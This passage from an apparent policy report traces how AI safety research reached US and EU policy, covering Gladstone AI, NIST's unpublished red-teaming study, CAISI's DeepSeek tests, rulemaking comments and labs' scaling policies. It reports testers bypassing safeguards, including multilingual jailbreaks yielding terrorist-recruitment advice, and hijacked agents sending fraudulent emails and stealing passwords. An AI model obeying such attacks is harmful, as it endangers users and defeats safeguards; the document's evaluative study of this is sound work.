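The federal government continued to oppose state rules after the Senate's vote. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Under SB 53, OES may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting if that standard is at least as strict. Newsom presented the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Within California, however, the law bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk.

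## US federal research: shelved, unpublished or used as argument

California's experts advised a governor who had asked them what a bill should contain and could sign it. In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned advice on AI from a small company called Gladstone AI, but the department could not adopt most of Gladstone's proposals without Congress. Two later federal projects did not depend on Congress. In 2024 NIST, the government's standards agency, took part in a study of weaknesses in AI products, but the report never came out. In 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, heavily publicized a study of Chinese models.

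### Gladstone AI's plan for the State Department

Gladstone had four staff and was about a year old when it got the commission in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. VentureBeat dates the start of the work to October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The department asked early about the dangers of advanced AI but did not get an answer until February 2024.

The three authors relied mainly on interviews. TIME reported that they spoke with more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Interviews are a good way to learn what worries people inside labs, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is. People who agree to talk to an AI safety company may also be more worried than their colleagues.

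*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one would not be fatal. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), the government would begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to build up basic oversight, then create a legal regime under a new regulatory agency, and finally extend that regime to other countries. The plan also called for legal limits on the computing power used to train models. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* highlighted a proposal to forbid the publication of open models, with prison sentences if necessary.

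The table shows who could have adopted each proposal.

| Proposal | Who had the authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on the AI supply chain | Mainly the Commerce Department | Controls on AI chips already existed from October 2022 |
| Limits on training compute | Congress | No federal limit |
| A new regulator | Congress | None; the federal framework for leading models is officially voluntary |
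| A ban on publishing open models | Congress | No ban; OpenAI published one in August 2025 |
| The same rules in other countries | The State Department, if other governments agreed | No domestic regime to extend |

Only the last proposal was clearly the State Department's responsibility, and it depended on a domestic law that Congress never passed. The department could have lobbied for the rest inside the government, but it had no power to create a regulator or make publishing a model a crime.

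The first proposal looks most like a success, but the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in the same month that Gladstone began work, so later controls continued an existing policy. In 2026 the government used export controls to limit access to some leading AI models, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter. This was closer to what Gladstone had in mind, but officials were responding to particular models more than two years after the report. They were already using export controls and didn't need the report to suggest them.

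The timing was also poor. President Biden had set out his administration's AI policy in an executive order in October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its plan, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A department that wanted stricter rules had less than a year to push for them, most of it during an election campaign.

The report's first page carries a notice that Gladstone produced it for the department's "review" and that its contents do not reflect the views of the department or the US government. Contractors' reports often carry such notices, so this one doesn't show that officials disagreed, but it did leave them free to ignore the proposals without explaining why. Newspapers and websites introduced the plan as a government-commissioned report, which gave it more authority than the State Department had given it. In Boswell's cases of symbolic use, a government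 gains credibility by commissioning research, but here the researchers probably gained more than the government did.

The report may still have had some conceptual use, since officials who read it could have learned to take loss of control over AI more seriously. The State Department now has a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* names as one of the government's centres of technical capacity. But ChatGPT and its successors gave officials many other reasons to think about AI in those years, so it is hard to credit Gladstone with the change.

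### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In autumn 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a two-stage red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers to find out how a system fails. The exercise was connected with ARIA, a NIST programme for assessing how AI systems behave in realistic use. The first stage took place online. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

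The organisers then invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers to a second stage in late October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. Four companies had submitted products for them to attack. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a Wired investigation published in August 2025, lists these as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's software for making video avatars and a security system from Robust Intelligence. It reports around 40 testers.

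The exercise aimed to find weaknesses in the products and to try out NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, by using six of its risk categories to plan the attacks. The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. They got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found that some of NIST's categories were too vague to be useful.

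Both kinds of finding had an obvious user. The companies could repair their products, and NIST could rewrite its own guide, so the study met more of Weiss's conditions for direct use than Gladstone's plan did.

But the report never appeared. One of the testers confirms this in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which notes that it was January 2025 at the time and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". People familiar with the matter told Wired that the government held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI's potential to help people make weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

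These explanations come mostly from anonymous sources, who may have been guessing at other people's motives. The change of president can't be the only cause, because a former NIST employee said it had already been "very difficult" to publish such studies under Biden. One innocent reason to delay is that a list of working attacks is useful to attackers until the companies have dealt with the vulnerabilities. That would justify leaving out details, but hardly many months of silence about the whole exercise.

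The timing supports the political explanation. The report was ready just as the administration changed, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the new administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for AI risk. Officials who expected such an order had reason not to publish a study built around NIST's existing categories. The plan also called for red teaming much like what the testers had done, so the administration seems not to have objected to the method.

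NIST did publish other work from the programme. In November 2025, ten months into the new administration, it released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations, built around scenarios involving spoilers, meals and travel. NIST therefore did not suppress the whole programme, but it did not publish the part in which testers had attacked named commercial products and criticised one of NIST's own documents.

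The result was also easy to leave unpublished. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, the programme was not designed for oversight, reporting or certification. No company or official needed the result to launch or approve a product. By contrast, when OpenAI or Anthropic runs a test before a release, someone is at least waiting for the result.

An unpublished report can still have an effect. The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they could have fixed some of the 139 weaknesses without anyone else knowing. Other developers and the buyers of these products got no information until the press coverage ten months later, and they still can't check the findings. Sedley found the same problem with politically awkward research in Britain, where outsiders often couldn't even find out that a report existed.

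Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with a Singaporean government agency in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it produced data for new tests, and the Singaporean government is pursuing the areas it identified for further work. The organisers have an interest in reporting such results. They are less open about the CAMLIS exercise, and in October 2025 still described their partner in it as an "undisclosed" part of the US government.

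### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan also directed CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. About two months later, on 30 September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

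| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model did better on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance |
| Hijacking (malicious instructions that divert an agent from its task) | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
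| Jailbreaking with a common technique | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Popularity | Downloads had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The hijacking result matters most to a company choosing a model. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. A business could use this finding to reject DeepSeek or restrict what its agents may do.

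Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as a victory, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim exaggerates a real lead. The second doesn't follow, because CAISI had tested one company from one country, and its results don't show whether a French or Canadian model is safe.

The commissioned questions also influenced the results. The action plan focused on "adversary" systems and foreign influence, so CAISI counted Chinese propaganda, a measure on which a Chinese model was always likely to do worse. This was reasonable to test, since China's government censors AI companies and American users may want to know the effect. But counting only one country's propaganda couldn't show which models were most neutral overall.

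Lutnick's use of the evaluation was largely symbolic. The administration had already decided that China was an adversary and that the world should use American AI, and it used the study's numbers to support both positions. This does not make the numbers wrong, and CAISI published them in enough detail for readers to see where Lutnick went beyond them. Nobody can make that comparison with the red-teaming report.

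NIST's announcement does not mention any ban, purchase or rule based on the findings. The series of evaluations that began with this one may have influenced one later decision. CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4, which NIST called the most capable Chinese model to date. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 32% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. In July 2026 NIST reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had broken into a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven.

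Three weeks later, Wired reported that the White House planned to extend its voluntary framework for leading models to open-weight models once they were capable enough. CAISI's result came early enough to influence this plan and was consistent with it, but the Center for AI Safety links the plan to a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months. The White House could have used either result or both.

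CAISI's research found a user more easily than the red-teamers' did because it answered a question the current administration had asked. But according to the America First Policy Institute, no statute authorises CAISI or the State Department's new bureau, so another administration could give them different questions or close them.

### Who cites evidence to regulators

Three cases can't show how federal agencies usually treat research. Better evidence comes from rulemaking, the process by which agencies turn a general law into detailed requirements. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written public comments, and must consider them before issuing the final version. It keeps the documents in a public file called a docket. Agencies also open dockets for requests for information, which seek advice before a rule is proposed.

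Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. They removed short comments, form letters and duplicates, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources each other group cited for every one a business cited. Differences in italics could be due to chance.

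| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | *1.6* | *1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | *2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | *1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Earlier scholars had warned that well-resourced companies could gain an advantage by overwhelming regulators with technical material, a tactic they called information capture. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. Companies cited fewer sources than any group except individuals, and mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited much more law. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations, or feel that their own experience is enough.

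Companies can have influence even with few citations, because they can also lobby officials, testify to Congress and talk to the press, and a regulator who wants to know how a model works may have to ask the firm that built it. Tran and colleagues also measured only what commenters supplied. They could not test its effect, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

Commenters often used the docket to promote their own work. More than half cited something their own organisation had produced, and 38 organisations, or 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of these citations. These organisations included civil society groups and universities as well as businesses.

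About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed when the commenter cited them. Citing preprints is normal in AI research, and if regulators waited for peer review, their evidence would be about obsolete models. But using preprints means officials have to judge for themselves whether a new paper is any good.

### What agencies change after reading comments

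Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined what agencies did with comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to summaries by Tran and colleagues and by Fan and Yao in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), agencies made no corresponding change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments only to reject them, especially comments from well-resourced groups.

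The remaining third is probably an upper limit on uptake, at least for comments that agencies cite, because an agency can change a rule for reasons of its own. Fan and Yao found that this is common at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They broke proposed rules into more than 12,000 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked which had changed in the final versions. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 52% of the others. Most of the revisions concerned obligations that no commenter in their sample had mentioned.

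Comments may have caused the 17-point gap, but when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules may both attract more comments and need more rewriting. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference, though it should have mattered if agencies were following their wishes.

*DOCKET* (2026) looked for a closer link in the wording, using a language model to compare 1,000 comments with the matching provisions of proposed and final rules. In 13.8% of cases, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words, and in 35.4% it rejected the suggestion. In the rest, the comment and the rule covered the same subject without any sign of influence.

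Shared wording is fairly good evidence of uptake, as with the threshold requirement that California's committee staff took from the experts' report. It isn't conclusive, since several commenters may have sent the same phrase, or the agency may have got it from a meeting. Shared wording was also more common in provisions the agency had added after the proposal (26%) than in those it had modified (11%). In the US cities, by contrast, departments were more willing to reword an old letter than to keep a new one. An agency may be more willing to borrow wording when it adds a provision because it has no text of its own to defend.

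### Citing research for legal protection

An agency that intends to keep its rule unchanged still has a strong reason to discuss the evidence against it. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider and respond to significant comments, a duty whose development Levin (2025) traces through Supreme Court decisions. A court can strike down a rule solely because the agency ignored an important objection, as Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) note in a guide to writing adverse comments.

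*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research suggesting that organised interests submit massive comments to "pack the record" for later lawsuits. Suppose a company sends an agency ten studies suggesting that a proposed safety test is unreliable. The agency's lawyers will want the final rule to mention those studies and explain why the test is good enough. If the company sues, the judge can see that the agency considered the studies, which protects the rule even if nobody at the agency ever thought of changing it.

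The findings in the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* fit this explanation. In rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They answered objections to a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed policy in response to those objections. Prasad describes a similar result for about 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the EPA. The agency acknowledged most of the comments but made no substantive changes in response to the campaigns.

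Citing research this way is symbolic use, because the agency has already chosen its policy and is using the research to defend it. It resembles what Boswell calls legitimising, except that the audience is a judge. Not all of Love's two-thirds is symbolic use, though. An official may read a study with an open mind and reasonably conclude that it is wrong, or may cite a comment that supports the rule as it stands. Neither changes the rule's text, and an outsider would have trouble telling either from a citation that a lawyer added to defend the rule.

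The legal duty to respond can also lead agencies to act on research. Cultural Heritage Partners notes that agencies sometimes drop a controversial part of a rule when they can't prepare an adequate answer to the objections in time. In that case, the research changes the rule because the agency can't easily ignore it.

No such duty applied to Gladstone's plan or the red-teaming report. An agency that proposes a rule must respond to significant comments from anyone, but it can usually shelve a report it paid for. Gladstone would have had a better claim to a reply if an agency had proposed a rule on training compute and the firm had submitted its report as a comment.

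### Republicans and Democrats cite different research

Most of Gladstone's plan needed a vote in Congress, where partisan division is another obstacle for research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in documents from congressional committees and from left- and right-leaning think tanks. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides.

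The 5% figure is low partly because many papers had only one citation and so could not have been cited by both parties. Furnas and colleagues calculated that the overlap would be 12 to 13% if party made no difference to who cited what. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, 31% had citations from both parties, compared with an expected 59%. The parties therefore share about half as much research as they would by chance, which is a serious division but less extreme than 5% suggests.

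Different interests explain only part of the gap, which remained when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited work on who gains and loses, while a right-leaning one cited work on jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited, only one appeared in both documents. Committees under Democratic control were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those under Republican control.

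A follow-up suggests that AI research is especially unlikely to be cited by both parties. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the overlap between the parties' citations was about half of what chance would produce in economics, but only 20 to 25% in computer science. Papers cited by both parties also tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints. AI safety research is mostly recent, and much of it circulates as preprints, so a study may be out of date by the time both parties cite it.

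## How safety policies went from a research proposal to law

One idea from AI safety research became law in California and the European Union. In 2023 a small team of evaluators proposed that labs should name dangerous capabilities in advance, test their models for them, and commit to particular safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. Within two years this was the usual way for labs and governments to think about severe risks from AI. It is probably the field's best example of conceptual use, although the labs have since weakened their promise to stop, the commitment that could cost them most.

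### The evaluators' proposal

The team was ARC Evals, which later became METR, and much of the design came from Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organisation. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things that a lab's policy should cover:

- limits: the observations that would make it unsafe to develop more capable models
- protections: the safeguards the lab needs in order to contain the risk
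- evaluation: how the lab will catch early signs of danger
- response: what it will do if a model passes a limit, including a pause if it can't improve its safeguards quickly
- accountability: how outsiders can tell whether the lab keeps its word

One of METR's examples was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The lab would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights. If it couldn't control the users, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to stop developing further models with the same ability.

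METR designed the proposal for both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Labs would pause if dangerous abilities appeared but could continue until then. METR also hoped that labs would work out practical details that regulators could borrow. It did not want voluntary policies to replace regulation, and in October 2023 it revised a paragraph after readers worried that the wording implied it did.

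Anthropic adopted the first such policy (Anthropic, 2023) on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. Anthropic added a lot of detail, including AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model was slightly below the level of ability that worried Anthropic.

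Anthropic clearly took up ARC Evals' idea. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own (Anthropic, 2023). But labs might have adopted such policies anyway. Anthropic also named government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States as influences, and METR pointed out that Britain's science secretary and a California state senator were already talking about responsible scaling.

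### From one policy to twelve

The British government brought the idea to the other labs. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it published guidance on "responsible capability scaling" and asked leading companies for their safety policies. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

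Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains how he thinks this influence works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and the British government's request could explain the timing equally well.

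Britain and South Korea then hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish the kind of policy that three labs already had. Four more companies joined later. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Because these promises were public, outsiders could check whether the companies kept them.

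By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR began this comparison, which found nine common elements, in August 2024. It quoted the labs' texts side by side so that companies writing their first policy and officials drafting rules could see what others had promised.

| Element | Number of the 12 policies that include it |
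|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six companies had policies with all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Every policy included the most general elements, but thresholds, thorough testing and conditions for stopping were less common. Some companies had adopted this type of document without the idea behind it. The policy of the Canadian company Cohere, for example, covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR does not list it as having capability thresholds.

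The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gave labs a place to compare methods. Its director, Chris Meserole, was also on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), along with academics and a Singaporean government agency. But the Forum's contribution to the spread of safety policies is hard to separate from that of its members.

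### From company policy to legal text

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which was finished in July 2025. The European Commission appointed independent researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the groups that drafted it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, was a vice-chair.

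The drafters turned a loose practice into requirements a regulator could check. Under the code, a company must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what models can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

The requirement for an unreached tier keeps a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule that required the company to define the warning signs for the next safety level before training models at the current one. Anthropic dropped this rule in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. Four months later, the EU code included a requirement much like it.

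California's SB 53 is less demanding on this point. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them decide how precise to make them. Legislative staff took this requirement from the experts' report, so the idea had passed from evaluators to labs, then to academics, and then to the people who wrote the law.

### Why intermediaries mattered

A boundary organisation works between researchers and decision-makers and answers to both. Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how such organisations helped people use science on problems such as farming and fisheries in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They argued that research is more likely to influence decisions if the people concerned find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible research is technically sound, and salient research bears on a choice somebody faces. Research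 is legitimate if those it affects think the process was fair and took their interests into account. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, inviting companies to help write a report may make it more useful to them but less trustworthy to everyone else.

METR fits this description fairly well. Its staff had credibility with labs because they had tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model. They made the proposal salient by supplying sample language that companies could adapt. Legitimacy was harder, because METR had to satisfy companies as well as people who thought the companies should stop. It has kept ties to both industry and government. It lists five large AI companies as former partners in pilot risk assessments and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

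The other intermediaries could do things that METR could not. The British government could get sixteen companies to sign a joint promise. The EU's drafters could consult companies and their critics and then settle on one text, backed by the authority of the AI Act.

However, their independence has limits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the California report, is set to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. This may make critics less likely to see such reports as neutral, though it doesn't show that the report was biased.

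A simpler explanation for the idea's success is that writing a policy is a small burden. Labs could publish documents describing much of what they already did, and legislators could require those documents without banning anything. The promise to pause helps to distinguish this explanation from the one that credits intermediaries. METR's template included the promise, Britain promoted it, and the companies at Seoul signed a version of it. If good intermediaries were enough, it should have lasted as well as the rest, but it has weakened more than any other part. This suggests that intermediaries helped the idea spread, while the burden of each part determined whether it survived. One case can't settle the matter, and without METR there might have been no pause commitment to weaken.

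### The promise to pause, in 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. The version in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and ended that unconditional commitment. The table compares the original policy with version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

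| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever it can't meet the requirements for a model's safety level | For "highly capable" models, if it clearly leads its rivals or if all relevant rivals can make a strong case that they have contained the risk |
| What other labs' behaviour changes | Their dangerous models are no excuse for Anthropic's | It determines whether Anthropic has a duty to delay |
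| Exceptions | An extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state | In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
| How Anthropic assesses danger | Tests at fixed intervals, with a safety margin | A reasoned argument, without a fixed set of tests |
| What it publishes | Test results where possible | A risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

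"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Suppose Anthropic has such a model, and a rival with weak safeguards is about to finish one too. Neither of the 2026 policy's duties to delay applies, because Anthropic doesn't clearly lead and not all of its rivals are safe. Anthropic may therefore go ahead if it explains its decision, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to stop until it had the right safeguards.

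Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

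Anthropic also says that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade many of them. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

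People close to Anthropic disagreed about whether it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what others did. The policy's 2023 text supports the commenter. It allowed revisions, but its emergency exception covered much narrower circumstances than ordinary competition, and a footnote ruled out using other companies' models to justify a lower standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider labs' safety commitments worthless.

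METR's original proposal was more flexible than Anthropic's first policy. METR suggested that a lab might continue despite the danger if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's current policy has a milder version of this. If the company relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, it must describe its efforts to get regulation, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve.

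The rewrite also made some requirements stricter. Anthropic must now commission an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, and it can ask for a review at any time.

### The other labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all spoken in favour of some form of pause, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time.

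The policies became broader as the pledges weakened. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks and added provisions on loss of control. The index links some of this work to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

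Anthropic's revised policy was soon tested. On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

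METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic had said in an earlier filing that it might meet the threshold "imminently". It also gave different reasons for its decision, namely its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the rule was meant to settle such questions in advance, and applying it still takes a lot of judgement.

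On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had given up its unconditional duty to pause releases. But the 2023 commitment also covered the development of more capable models, and Amodei still considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. He presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and proposes a law that would include limits on speed. Without such a law, the company can end its pause whenever it likes.

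### Grades and enforcement

Critics suspect that many of these policies are symbolic and change little about what companies do. The summer 2026 index gives this view some support. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
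| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, had still not published a framework.

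The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict controls on AI, and one of the reviewers runs Encode, which has campaigned for state AI laws. The grades depend mostly on what companies disclose, so a secretive lab with good practices would get low grades. Even so, the criticism of the frameworks is based on published texts that anyone can check.

Defenders of the policies reply that a weak public commitment is better than none, because outsiders can hold a company to it. METR could dispute Anthropic's view of its July models only because Anthropic had published a threshold. Anthropic also has to report progress on its safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October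 2026, almost three months early, though this was Anthropic's own assessment.

The law strengthens this reply, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be legally enforceable. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise also has a reason to promise less, and California regulators can't make it adopt a stricter framework. The EU code reduces this problem by specifying some of what a policy must contain.

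## Funders: whether commissioned research moves grants

A foundation can act on research more easily than a lab or a government can, because it only has to change where it sends its money rather than delay a product or pass a law. The best-documented case in AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began funding work on AI risk in 2015, mostly with money from its partner Good Ventures. Its own researchers wrote three long reports on questions that affect how much to spend on AI, and in 2023 it offered prizes to outsiders for arguments that might change its views.

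### Three reports on the future of AI

Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In outline, she looked for the first year t in which

A(t) ≥ R / K(t),

where A(t) is the computation a developer could afford for training a model, R is the amount training would have needed with the methods of 2020, and K(t) is the factor by which better methods have since reduced that need. She based R on comparisons with biology. Her central estimate was about 10²⁸ operations if training resembles the learning of one human lifetime, and about 10⁴¹ if it resembles the whole of evolution. After weighing these and four other possibilities, she arrived at a median date of 2050.

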